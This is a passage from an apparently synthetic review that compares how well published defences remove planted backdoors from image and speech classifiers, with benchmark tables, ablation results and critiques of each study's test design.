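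The assumptions matter more, especially for neurons that are inactive on all the clean images. TSBD's unlearning, FT-SAM, NGF and the first phase of Logit-Margin Repulsion all base the direction of their updates on gradients from clean images, so they can change these neurons only if changes elsewhere in the network activate them. Fast FIP can change them as a side effect, because each singular value affects many weights.

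FST and D3 don't have this limitation in the final layer. The gradient of FST's penalty ⟨W, W₀⟩ is W₀, so every step pushes each weight away from its original value, whether or not the clean images use it. With the norm fixed, D3's distance term has a similar effect once W's direction has begun to change. Reconstructed TAC reaches these weights through the vector s, which adds artificial activity to the features that favour the target class. Their outgoing weights then get a gradient even when clean images never activate those features.

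All three methods nevertheless act on how the final layer uses the features. The neurons in earlier layers that detect the trigger change only as much as fine-tuning on clean images requires, so after the repair they may still respond to the trigger much as they did before.

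## Benchmark tests by the methods' authors on image classifiers

These repair methods start from different ideas about where a backdoor lies, but their developers mostly test them in the same way. They plant known backdoors in small convolutional networks, repair the networks with a few clean images, and compare clean accuracy and ASR before and after. In their developers' tests on CIFAR-10, TSBD, FT-SAM and D3 reduced the average ASR from above 95% to below 3% and slightly raised average clean accuracy. These averages need careful interpretation because ordinary fine-tuning already removes several of the backdoors, and the results for one method can differ widely between papers.

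### The usual design

Zhu et al., Lin et al. and Wei et al. all take their attack settings from BackdoorBench. The attacker poisons 10% of the training data and usually has a single target class. BadNets uses a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner, or 6 × 6 on the larger pictures of Tiny ImageNet, and Blended mixes in a Hello Kitty picture at 20% strength. Most of the networks are PreAct-ResNet18s, and others are VGG19-BNs, which are 19-layer convolutional networks.

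The defender gets 5% of the training images, which is a very different amount of help on each dataset:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Defender's images | Defender's images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 250 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | about 1,960 | about 46 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 25 |

The tests use SIG only on CIFAR-10, because SIG marks only images of the target class and no class in the other two datasets makes up 10% of the training data.

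### TSBD on CIFAR-10

Lin and colleagues compared TSBD with eight other defences on eight attacks. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent.

| Attack | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | TSBD | Accuracy change with TSBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 89.96 / 1.48 | 90.72 / 1.31 | −0.60 |
| Blended | 93.47 / 99.92 | 92.78 / 96.11 | 91.61 / 2.61 | −1.86 |
| Input-aware | 90.67 / 98.26 | 93.12 / 1.72 | 93.06 / 1.94 | +2.39 |
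| LF | 93.19 / 99.28 | 92.37 / 78.44 | 91.20 / 2.64 | −1.99 |
| SIG | 84.48 / 98.27 | 90.80 / 2.37 | 90.41 / 1.27 | +5.93 |
| SSBA | 92.88 / 97.86 | 92.14 / 74.79 | 91.57 / 1.66 | −1.31 |
| Trojan | 93.42 / 100.00 | 92.42 / 5.99 | 91.76 / 5.06 | −1.66 |
| WaNet | 91.25 / 89.73 | 93.48 / 17.10 | 93.26 / 0.88 | +2.01 |
| Average | 91.34 / 97.29 | 92.13 / 34.75 | 91.70 / 2.18 | +0.36 |

TSBD had the lowest average ASR of the nine defences. I-BAU came second at 17.44%, but its average accuracy was only 87.86%. Neural Cleanse had lower ASRs than TSBD on LF (1.41%) and SSBA (0.58%), but it had no effect on the Blended and SIG backdoors. More impressively, TSBD never failed outright, with a worst ASR of 5.06% compared with 50.53% for I-BAU.

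Average accuracy rose by 0.36 points after TSBD because gains on the SIG, Input-aware and WaNet networks outweighed losses of 0.6 to 2 points on the other five. Without the SIG network, the average change is a loss of 0.43 points. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the same three networks slightly more than TSBD did, so the gains come from further training on clean images, not from anything specific to TSBD. An owner whose network was already well trained should expect to lose a point or two.

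The fall in average ASR is just as uneven. Ordinary fine-tuning left an average ASR of 83.1% on Blended, LF and SSBA, compared with 2.3% for TSBD. Those three attacks account for about 93% of TSBD's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, since the averages on the other five were 5.7% and 2.1%. The average gap would shrink if the benchmark included more attacks like SIG and grow if it included more like Blended.

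### Other datasets and networks

TSBD reduces accuracy more on Tiny ImageNet. Average accuracy fell from 56.22% to 53.83%, with each of the seven networks losing between 1.8 and 3.5 points, while ASR fell from 99.19% to 1.01%. With only 25 clean images per class, fine-tuning probably restores less of what the first stage of TSBD erases. Ordinary fine-tuning kept accuracy at 55.63% but left an average ASR of 40.94%.

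On four of the Tiny ImageNet attacks (BadNets, Input-aware, Trojan and WaNet), ordinary fine-tuning reduced ASR to 1.65% or less. It lowered those networks' accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 2.1 for TSBD. A defender who knew the attack could therefore choose fine-tuning in these cases, but a real defender does not know which attack was used.

On GTSRB, TSBD reduced the average ASR from 92.19% to 0.93%, while accuracy fell from 97.90% to 97.43%. Neural Cleanse averaged 96.47% accuracy and 1.50% ASR, so TSBD's lead over the other defences is much smaller than on CIFAR-10. TSBD again did worst against a whole-picture trigger, Blended, where it left an ASR of 5.94% and lost three points of accuracy.

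The results on VGG19-BN are less favourable to TSBD. On CIFAR-10, the pruning method ANP left an average ASR of 0.93%, against 5.06% for TSBD, and had a higher DER. However, ANP's accuracy was lower, averaging 86.05% against 89.76% for TSBD, and it reduced the WaNet network's accuracy from 84.58% to 78.04%. On Input-aware, TSBD left an ASR of 13.29%, slightly above the 13.08% left by ordinary fine-tuning.

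ANP left an average ASR of 36.53% on the ResNets, so a defence's ranking can depend heavily on the architecture. The VGG19-BN averages include an LF backdoor that barely worked even before repair, with an ASR of 13.83%. Without it, TSBD's average ASR would be 5.5%.

Lin and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters across it. They used CIFAR-10 and two attacks:

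| Method | Input-aware: accuracy (%) | Input-aware: ASR (%) | WaNet: accuracy (%) | WaNet: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 91.65 | 92.30 | 89.12 | 80.95 |
| TSBD | 86.11 | 4.43 | 88.43 | 1.59 |
| ANP | 90.40 | 50.69 | 89.12 | 80.95 |
| CLP | 90.55 | 79.34 | 89.12 | 80.95 |

TSBD clearly weakened both backdoors, but this is an easy test. The comparison leaves out ordinary fine-tuning, which had worked well on Input-aware and fairly well on WaNet in the ResNets. It also leaves out Blended, LF and SSBA, the attacks on which TSBD most needs testing. The two competing methods were also at a disadvantage, because the versions tested here detect backdoors using batch-normalisation layers, which a standard vision transformer does not have. TSBD lost 5.5 points on Input-aware, more than it lost in any test on the convolutional networks.

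### What ordinary fine-tuning already removes

Zhu and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning against most of the same attacks a year before TSBD. Together, the two papers give a fairly full record of how well it works. The table shows the remaining ASR, in percent. All networks are PreAct-ResNet18s unless marked VGG.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (Lin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 (Zhu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, VGG (Lin and colleagues) | GTSRB (Lin and colleagues) | Tiny ImageNet (Lin and colleagues) | Tiny ImageNet (Zhu and colleagues) |
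|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.48 | 1.70 | 27.59 | 5.09 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| SIG | 2.37 | 5.74 | 4.28 | – | – | – |
| WaNet | 17.10 | 1.26 | 5.72 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Input-aware | 1.72 | 65.85 | 13.08 | 29.81 | 1.65 | 0.68 |
| Trojan | 5.99 | 35.50 | 7.17 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 37.11 |
| SSBA | 74.79 | 90.04 | 70.22 | 99.10 | 91.57 | 92.08 |
| LF | 78.44 | 93.89 | (never worked) | 79.98 | 94.87 | 94.14 |
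| Blended | 96.11 | 82.22 | 86.82 | 100.00 | 97.73 | 87.18 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removes or greatly weakens BadNets, SIG and WaNet backdoors, but it fails on Blended, LF and SSBA whenever the backdoor worked before fine-tuning. Blended, LF and SSBA all spread a faint pattern over the whole image, but this cannot fully explain why their backdoors survive, because SIG's stripes also cover the whole image and fine-tuning removes its backdoor.

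The results for Input-aware and Trojan are less predictable. The first two columns use the same dataset, architecture, poisoning rate and share of clean data, yet fine-tuning left an ASR of 1.72% on one Input-aware network and 65.85% on the other, possibly because the first network had a clean accuracy of only 90.67% before repair, against 94.03% for the second. A network that fits the clean images less well has larger gradients on them, so fine-tuning moves its weights further. This explanation does not fit the WaNet results, where the network from Lin and colleagues also had the lower starting accuracy but its backdoor survived better.

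### FT-SAM and D3

Zhu and colleagues tested FT-SAM on ten attacks. Besides the eight in the TSBD tests, they used a version of BadNets in which the trigger moves every class to the next one, and a clean-label attack (CLA) that, like SIG, leaves all the labels correct. Their averages were:

| Dataset | Before repair (accuracy / ASR, %) | Ordinary fine-tuning | I-BAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
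| CIFAR-10 | 91.24 / 95.71 | 91.83 / 38.81 | 88.19 / 5.73 | 92.10 / 2.47 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.35 / 89.64 | 55.75 / 41.76 | 52.42 / 60.54 | 52.18 / 1.16 |

FT-SAM's gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10 has much the same cause as TSBD's. The networks with SIG and CLA started at about 84.5% and gained more than six points each, while the other eight lost half a point on average. On Tiny ImageNet, all eight networks lost between 3.5 and 5 points. The average ASR before repair on Tiny ImageNet is below 90% because one backdoor, the version of BadNets with many target classes, had an ASR of only 27.81%.

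TSBD's average loss on Tiny ImageNet was 2.4 points, against 4.2 for FT-SAM. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two groups repaired different networks and Lin and colleagues did not include FT-SAM among the eight methods they compared with TSBD.

The later tests of D3 allow a better comparison on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues downloaded backdoored networks from BackdoorBench where it offered them. The networks' accuracy and ASR before repair match those reported by Lin and colleagues to two decimal places on all seven attacks that both groups used, and so do the results of ordinary fine-tuning. Both groups therefore almost certainly repaired the same networks. The averages below cover those seven attacks and leave out Trojan.

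| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Average ASR (%) | Highest ASR on any attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 91.04 | 96.91 | 99.92 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.09 | 38.86 | 96.11 |
| I-BAU | 87.50 | 19.52 | 50.53 |
| SAU | 89.91 | 1.04 | 1.84 |
| FT-SAM | 92.46 | 3.91 | 11.61 |
| TSBD | 91.69 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
| D3 | 91.93 | 0.46 | 1.31 |

SAU generates small image changes that act like triggers and trains the network to resist them. The TSBD row comes from Lin and colleagues, and all the other rows come from Wei and colleagues.

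On these networks, FT-SAM kept the most accuracy, while D3 had the lowest ASR, followed by TSBD and then FT-SAM. D3 has no gradient penalty but does slightly better than TSBD on both average accuracy and average ASR, so penalising gradients is evidently not necessary for a good score on this benchmark. The gaps among the three methods are small and each group had tuned its own method, so the much larger gap between any of them and ordinary fine-tuning is more convincing.

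### FIP and the limits of comparison

Karim and colleagues gave FIP the widest range of image tests, including the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. The table shows the average drop in ASR and accuracy, in percentage points, for FIP and for their own run of FT-SAM.

| Dataset | Attacks | FIP: fall in ASR | FIP: fall in accuracy | FT-SAM: fall in ASR | FT-SAM: fall in accuracy |
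|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 95.86 | 2.28 | 94.29 | 4.53 |
| GTSRB | 11 | 97.51 | 1.47 | 96.07 | 3.58 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 96.10 | 3.08 | 93.91 | 5.85 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 95.44 | 2.40 | 94.80 | 4.24 |

In these tests, FIP's main advantage over FT-SAM was higher accuracy, by around two points or more, since the two reduced ASR by nearly the same amount. FIP left an average ASR of about 3.5% on CIFAR-10. Its worst result there was 14.60%, on a composite attack whose trigger combines ordinary image features.

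These figures are not directly comparable with those for TSBD, because Karim and colleagues used several different attacks, a 5% poisoning rate on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, and a ResNet34 for Tiny ImageNet. Their main CIFAR-10 results also seem to use 500 clean images instead of 2,500, since the BadNets figures are identical to those they list elsewhere for 500 images.

FT-SAM raised accuracy by 0.86 points in the CIFAR-10 tests of Zhu and colleagues but lowered it by 4.53 points in those of Karim and colleagues. The smaller dataset Karim and colleagues used explains part of the difference. When Zhu and colleagues used 500 images, FT-SAM lowered the BadNets network's accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 6.8 points in the tests of Karim and colleagues.

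Ordinary fine-tuning was also much more competitive in this setting. Karim and colleagues measured the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that a repaired network assigns to their true class, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.38% on Blended. At most 18.62% of those images could therefore have received the attacker's label, whereas both groups using BackdoorBench settings found an ASR above 80%. Over the 12 attacks in this test, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 76.0% and FIP 79.4%. FIP's 3.4-point lead is far smaller than the ASR gaps between ordinary fine-tuning and TSBD or FT-SAM.

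FIP's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was also small on multi-label tasks, in which a network lists every object in a picture. On three such datasets, the ASR was about 85% before repair, between 17.2% and 19.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 13.8% and 16.1% after FIP. Both methods left the ASR well above the low single figures that are usual on CIFAR-10.

Karim and colleagues also applied FIP to networks that had no backdoor, which matters because an owner may only suspect one. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, 1.6 on ImageNet and 2.9 on Tiny ImageNet. Lin and colleagues tested TSBD the same way on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and describe the damage as slight.

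The tables in the FIP paper are also inconsistent with one another. The result listed for I-BAU on BadNets in one table is listed for ANP in another, and FIP's ASR on SIG is 0.92% in the main table but 0.12% in two others. These errors would not overturn an average fall of 95 points, but they matter when FIP leads a rival method by only one or two points.

### Newer methods

The two methods that first identify the target class also have good headline results. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* trained its own ResNet-18s with six attacks. On CIFAR-10, its repair lowered average accuracy from 93.73% to 92.24% and average ASR from 99.71% to 2.43%. On GTSRB, accuracy fell from 94.23% to 93.94% and ASR from 98.95% to 2.39%. The new method had the highest DER on Tiny ImageNet, at 0.981, but FT-SAM's was slightly higher on CIFAR-10 and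 SAU's was slightly higher on GTSRB.

Oddly, the method's weakest result on CIFAR-10 was against BadNets, where it left an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.88%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the ASR of BadNets to below 2% in two other sets of CIFAR-10 tests with ResNets. The main comparison does not include ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether these BadNets networks were harder to repair or the method handles this attack badly.

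*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* tests more architectures but uses only 12 classes of ImageNet and 100 of the 200 in Tiny ImageNet. Fewer classes make classification easier, so the accuracies are not comparable with those on the full datasets. In the supplementary tests, the repair reduced ASR to 1.61% or less for all 16 combinations of attack and network. But all six figures for the Blended attack on VGG16 are identical to those on MobileNetV2, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

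A repaired network can have a low ASR and still misclassify many triggered images. On the vision transformer with the Blended backdoor, the repaired network gave the attacker's label to only 0.91% of triggered images, but it classified just 67.58% of them correctly, compared with 94.00% of clean images. Nearly a third of the triggered images received some other wrong label. The Hello Kitty overlay may have caused some of these errors by making the images harder to recognise, and running the same images through a network without a backdoor would show how many.

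### What developers' own tests leave open

The main comparisons give one figure for each attack and method, with no measure of how much it would vary if the researchers trained and repaired the network again. Lin and colleagues wrote in the conference checklist that they had no error bars, and that following BackdoorBench's settings ensured a fair comparison. Shared settings do make a comparison fairer, but they do not show how much the results depend on chance.

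The choice of test images adds little random error. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, so an ASR of 2% has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points. Judging by the two Input-aware networks, results could vary far more between training runs.

Rival groups also run most of the baselines. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* reports that TSBD left an average ASR of 47.38% on CIFAR-10, against 2.18% in the tests by TSBD's developers. Developers know how to adjust their own method and have less reason to spend time on someone else's. Some do adjust the baselines. Lin and colleagues, for example, cut RNP's clean data from 5% to 0.5% because it worked badly with more.

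Shaokui Wei co-authored the TSBD, FT-SAM and D3 papers and BackdoorBench. This overlap helps keep the tests consistent, but agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

The choice of settings is a subtler problem, because developers can see the ASR while they work and a defender cannot. Zhu and colleagues use a shift four times as large on Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB as on CIFAR-10. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, the weight on the second loss term is 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 2.0 for GTSRB and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet. A defender with a new dataset would have to guess these values. This is less of a problem for TSBD, because Lin and colleagues list a single set of default values. Choosing the settings using some attacks and reporting results on others would be a stricter test.

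Most of the attacks in these benchmarks also date from before the defences, so the attacker could not prepare for them. Karim and colleagues tested one exception, in which the attacker plants BadNets while keeping the loss smooth to hide the sharpness that FIP targets. At the strongest setting, this lowered the backdoor's ASR from 100% to 76.04% before any repair. FIP then reduced it to 6.95%, compared with 1.86% for ordinary BadNets, and accuracy fell by six points instead of 3.6.

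## Ablation experiments on the gradient penalty

An ablation experiment removes one component of a method to measure what that component contributes. TSBD first resets suspect weights to zero and then fine-tunes with the gradient-norm penalty, so either step could be responsible for its low ASR. GN-FT uses only the penalty, so removing the penalty leaves ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the penalty raises ASR by about three points in TSBD and by more than eighty in GN-FT.

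### The penalty with and without a reset

Lin and colleagues ran their ablation on four CIFAR-10 networks. They measured each network after the reset, and again after fine-tuning it with or without the penalty. The table also includes their results for ordinary fine-tuning with no reset. It gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent.

| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning, no reset | Reset only | Reset, then ordinary fine-tuning | Reset, then penalty |
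|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.96 / 1.48 | 80.94 / 0.00 | 90.66 / 1.69 | 90.72 / 1.37 |
| Blended | 92.78 / 96.11 | 82.72 / 0.00 | 91.40 / 6.39 | 91.61 / 2.61 |
| LF | 92.37 / 78.44 | 82.42 / 0.00 | 91.51 / 5.57 | 91.20 / 2.64 |
| SSBA | 92.14 / 74.79 | 83.10 / 0.00 | 91.12 / 7.60 | 91.57 / 1.66 |

The reset brings ASR to zero but lowers accuracy by about ten points. Ordinary fine-tuning after the reset restores most of that accuracy but also a little of the backdoor, leaving an average ASR of 5.3%. Adding the penalty lowers the average to 2.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning without a reset leaves 62.7%, so the reset accounts for about 57 points of the improvement and the penalty for about 3, though neither was needed on BadNets.

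The penalty looks better in relative terms. It removed 78% of the ASR that ordinary fine-tuning left on SSBA, 59% on Blended and 53% on LF. These differences are too large to come from the choice of test images, but each figure comes from a single run.

The figures in the reset-only column are identical to those from a separate experiment, in which Lin and colleagues kept zeroing neurons until ASR was at most 0.05%. The full method instead zeroes a fixed 15% of neurons. Either 15% happened to be the stopping point for all four networks, or the column describes different networks from the ones they fine-tuned. If the networks are different, the fine-tuned ones may have started with some of the backdoor still working, in which case fine-tuning restored less of it than the table suggests.

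In GN-FT there is no reset. Zhou and colleagues compared the penalty with ordinary fine-tuning on ResNets that recognise ten spoken commands, again with 5% of the clean training data:

| Attack | Before repair (accuracy / ASR, %) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio BadNets | 92.44 / 99.27 | 91.32 / 99.38 | 91.06 / 2.92 |
| Ultrasonic | 93.68 / 100.00 | 92.68 / 100.00 | 90.50 / 0.20 |
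| JingleBack | 92.84 / 97.42 | 90.71 / 72.19 | 89.98 / 15.99 |

Ultrasonic uses a trigger pitched too high for people to hear, and JingleBack alters the style of the recording. Ordinary fine-tuning had no effect on two of the backdoors and only weakened the third. The penalty reduced the average ASR from 90.5% to 6.4% and lowered accuracy by about one point. It appears to account for nearly all of the defence's effect here.

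### Why the two ablations differ

Part of the difference comes from the order of the steps. After the reset and ordinary fine-tuning, no network in the TSBD ablation had an ASR above 7.6%, so the penalty had little left to remove. Lin and colleagues did not test the penalty without the reset. If the penalty alone cut the ASR of Blended from 96% to 5%, either step would be nearly sufficient, and whichever came second would seem to add little.

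FT-SAM's ablations do include the corresponding run. Zhu and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning or FT-SAM after two pruning methods: the first step of Fine-Pruning, which removes the neurons least active on clean data, and ANP. These are the average ASRs over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, in percent, with the benefit calculated before rounding:

| First step | Then ordinary fine-tuning | Then FT-SAM | Benefit of FT-SAM |
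|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 2.4 | 41.5 |
| Pruning of inactive neurons | 18.5 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| ANP | 18.8 | 2.0 | 16.9 |

FT-SAM helped far more when no other step came before it. Pruning inactive neurons first even made its result worse, mainly because ASR on the clean-label attack (CLA) rose from 3.52% to 33.76%. If the gradient-norm penalty behaves the same way, a small benefit in TSBD is consistent with a large one in GN-FT.

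The pruning results also suggest how a reset helps fine-tuning. Pruning alone left the Blended backdoor with an ASR of 99.31%, but ordinary fine-tuning then reduced it to 8.32%, compared with 82.22% without pruning. This is probably because pruning lowered accuracy to 81.25%, so fine-tuning had more errors to correct, which produced larger gradients and moved the weights further. TSBD's reset does similar damage, so part of its benefit may come from that damage rather than from choosing the right weights to reset.

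Pruning does not always remove a backdoor. When Lin and colleagues ran Fine-Pruning with BackdoorBench's settings, the Blended network kept an ASR of 99.26%. They also replaced Fine-Pruning's activation ranking with their own measure, NWC, and ASR fell on most of the eight attacks with little change in accuracy. The choice of neurons therefore seems to matter, at least in Fine-Pruning.

A second explanation is that the penalty can lengthen training steps more in GN-FT than in TSBD. Its extra term, λHu, does not shrink with the gradient. After TSBD's reset, the network makes many mistakes and its gradient is large, so the term changes each step only a little. GN-FT starts from a network that already fits its clean data, where the same term can make each step several times longer. This would explain why the penalty mattered more in GN-FT, although the toy-network theorem of Karakida and colleagues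 suggested the opposite.

If the gradient penalty works because it leads to longer steps, a higher learning rate might help ordinary fine-tuning as much. Zhou and colleagues do not state the learning rate or the number of epochs, so a reader cannot tell whether they tested ordinary fine-tuning fairly. The failure of ordinary fine-tuning on Audio BadNets is surprising, since it easily removes the similar BadNets backdoor from CIFAR-10 networks. A learning rate that was too low would explain the difference.

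The domain might also matter. Backdoored neurons had distinctive gradients in the speech networks of Zhou and colleagues but not in the image network of Zhu and colleagues, so the penalty could be more effective in speech. But the two groups measured gradients differently, and the speech networks also differ in architecture and training, so this comparison is weak evidence.

Zhu and colleagues came close to testing the penalty alone on images. They ran SAM without FT-SAM's relative limit on the same CIFAR-10 networks, with no reset. To first order, this is the gradient-norm penalty with α = 1. The average ASR over ten attacks was 4.19%, compared with 38.81% for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.47% for FT-SAM. The highest ASR was 14.02%, for Trojan. Such a penalty can evidently remove image backdoors without a reset, which counts against the idea that it works only in speech. However, the shift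 had a length of 0.5, ten times the usual r, and the first-order approximation is less reliable at that distance. The corresponding λ is also 0.5, about 14 times the value in TSBD and GN-FT.

A decisive experiment would fine-tune the same backdoored image and speech networks with the reset alone, the penalty alone, both, and neither. It would try several learning rates for each combination, choose among them by clean accuracy alone, and record how far the weights moved. If ordinary fine-tuning matched the penalty after moving the weights equally far, step length would explain the penalty's effect. If the penalty still did better, the direction of its steps would matter too. Several runs per setting would show how much the results vary by chance. The experiment should take little compute, since Lin and colleagues timed the penalised fine-tuning of a CIFAR-10 network at 21 seconds.

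### Learning rate and strength of the penalty

TSBD's results depend strongly on the learning rate of the second stage. Lin and colleagues tested four rates, all with the reset and the penalty, on eight attacks:

| Learning rate | Average accuracy (%) | Average ASR (%) | Highest ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.43 | 6.69 | 32.87 (Trojan) |
| 0.01 (default) | 91.70 | 2.18 | 5.06 (Trojan) |
| 0.001 | 92.50 | 7.12 | 15.19 (Blended) |
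| 0.0001 | 91.83 | 15.37 | 37.03 (LF) |

Across the four attacks in the ablation, fine-tuning with the penalty at a learning rate of 0.001 left an average ASR of 9.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning at 0.01 left 5.3%. Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore raised ASR more than removing the penalty did. A defender who chose the rate by clean accuracy would pick 0.001, the most accurate of the four rates, and would have no way of knowing that ASR was more than three times as high as at the default rate.

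The penalty's own settings seem to matter much less, but the test of them is weak. Lin and colleagues varied r from 0.01 to 0.2 with α at 0.7, and α from 0.1 to 0.9 with r at 0.05. The penalty's strength, λ = rα, therefore varied 28-fold, from 0.005 to 0.14. ASR stayed between 1.04% and 1.63%, and accuracy between 89.64% and 91.32%. They conclude that the method is insensitive to both settings.

The paper tests the penalty's strength only on a BadNets network, though. On that network, ordinary fine-tuning leaves an ASR of 1.69% after the reset and 1.48% without it. That leaves almost no backdoor for the penalty to remove, so its strength could hardly make a difference. The same test on SSBA, where the penalty reduced ASR from 7.60% to 1.66%, would be much more informative.

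Some of the variation in the BadNets accuracies may be random. Accuracy was 90.66% with no penalty, 91.32% with α at 0.1 and 90.68% with α at 0.9. I find it hard to see why accuracy would rise by two-thirds of a point with a weak penalty and fall back with a strong one. If this is noise, the accuracy differences of up to 0.45 points between penalised and ordinary fine-tuning in the TSBD ablation are too small to mean much.

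Zhou and colleagues did not vary r or α. They used the default values, arguing that both mainly affect the quality of the approximation and that earlier work had covered them well. This is true of r up to a point, but α also sets the strength of the penalty, and values tuned for accuracy on ordinary images are no guide to removing a backdoor from a speech network.

For FT-SAM, Zhu and colleagues varied the limit on the relative shift from 1 to 8 on four attacks and found that a wide range of values worked. Small shifts sometimes left part of the backdoor in place, most clearly on Blended and LF. This is a better test than the one for TSBD because ordinary fine-tuning fails on both of those attacks.

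### Gradient norms and weight norms in FT-SAM

FT-SAM updates the weights with a gradient computed at the shifted weights, and Zhu and colleagues examined why that gradient is so much larger than the ordinary one. As they increased the permitted shift step by step, the average gradient norm over the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer rose under every attack they plotted. They also found that plain SAM already shifts neurons with large weights, and so those with high TAC, more than others, and that FT-SAM's relative limit on the shift strengthens this tendency.

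The removal is also fast. In the paper's run on the Blended network, ASR fell from 97.71% to 28.26% in the first epoch (about ten training steps), to 10.32% after three epochs and to 5.0% after seven. Gradient norms and TAC remained correlated until most of the backdoor was gone. Most of the repair therefore happened while the updates were large, so step length is again a plausible part of the explanation.

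The theory behind TSBD and GN-FT is that fine-tuning should keep the gradient norm small, whereas FT-SAM uses gradients with unusually large norms. These are not strictly contradictory, because FT-SAM computes its gradients at the shifted weights, while the penalty applies to the norm at the unshifted ones. But neither Lin and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report the gradient norm of a repaired network. Their ablations show that adding the penalty lowers ASR, but not whether it does so by reducing the gradient norm.

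Zhou and colleagues' plots of a repaired speech network have a similar gap because they don't show the network after ordinary fine-tuning. After GN-FT, the network had fewer backdoored neurons and the triggered recordings no longer formed a separate cluster, but the penalty may not be the cause. Zhu and colleagues did make this comparison for images, and found that the cluster remained after ordinary fine-tuning but scattered after FT-SAM.

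Zhu and colleagues also tried a much simpler penalty, γ‖θ‖², which grows with the size of the weights and does not involve the gradient norm. The table gives accuracy and then ASR, in percent.

| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.05 | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 92.48 / 82.22 | 91.80 / 7.73 | 89.13 / 1.24 | 28.44 / 1.59 | 92.44 / 4.91 |
| LF | 92.37 / 93.89 | 91.75 / 33.13 | 90.54 / 13.59 | 35.85 / 17.08 | 91.07 / 3.81 |
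| SSBA | 92.47 / 90.04 | 91.69 / 9.24 | 89.04 / 2.58 | 49.13 / 2.18 | 92.12 / 2.80 |

With γ at 0.005, the weight penalty achieves most of FT-SAM's effect on Blended and SSBA and lowers accuracy by less than a point. It is much worse than FT-SAM on LF, and raising γ only tenfold ruins the network. Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude that FT-SAM is easier to use. Still, anyone claiming that penalising gradients is what removes a backdoor should compare it with a weight penalty, and the ablations of TSBD and GN-FT do not include this comparison. In principle, the weight penalty has the advantage of shrinking neurons that are dormant on clean data as well as active ones.

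### Amount of clean data

With less clean data, TSBD still suppresses the backdoor but loses accuracy. Lin and colleagues varied the defender's share of CIFAR-10 from 10% down to 0.5%, which is 250 images, and averaged the results over eight attacks:

| Clean data | Average accuracy (%) | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.18 | 2.99 |
| 5% | 91.70 | 2.18 |
| 1% | 89.63 | 2.87 |
| 0.5% | 86.42 | 2.93 |

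Some networks lost much more accuracy than the average. With 250 images, the accuracy of the BadNets network fell from 91.32% to 81.13%, barely above its level immediately after the reset in the ablation. Apparently, so few images cannot restore what the reset erases. More data also did not always help against the backdoor, as the ASR of Blended was 5.79% with 10% clean data and 2.61% with 5%.

GN-FT needs more data. Zhou and colleagues tested it with data shares from 2% to 40% on the three attacks in their ablation. The table lists accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), both in percent.

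| Clean data | Audio BadNets | Ultrasonic | JingleBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85.20 / 10.00 | 85.15 / 5.86 | 85.51 / 11.66 |
| 5% | 91.06 / 2.92 | 90.50 / 0.21 | 89.98 / 15.99 |
| 10% | 93.46 / 3.54 | 92.87 / 1.04 | 92.87 / 5.26 |
| 20% | 95.17 / 3.31 | 94.70 / 2.47 | 94.75 / 3.64 |
| 40% | 95.89 / 2.88 | 95.64 / 0.76 | 95.64 / 2.66 |

With 2% of the data, accuracy is seven to nine points below its level before repair. From 20% upwards it is higher than before repair, so the delivered networks could still improve considerably on ordinary speech. Zhou and colleagues did not run ordinary fine-tuning at these shares, so the gain may not come from the penalty. More data also means more training steps per epoch. If they kept the number of epochs fixed, the weights could move further, and ordinary fine-tuning might have improved too. An owner with 40% of a clean dataset might also consider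 training a new network, which would have no backdoor.

FT-SAM's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning grew as data became scarcer. Zhu and colleagues tested it with fixed settings on 10%, 5% and 1% of CIFAR-10. Its average ASR over ten attacks stayed between 2.2% and 2.5%, while average accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90.4%. With ordinary fine-tuning, average ASR was 33%, 39% and 48%, respectively.

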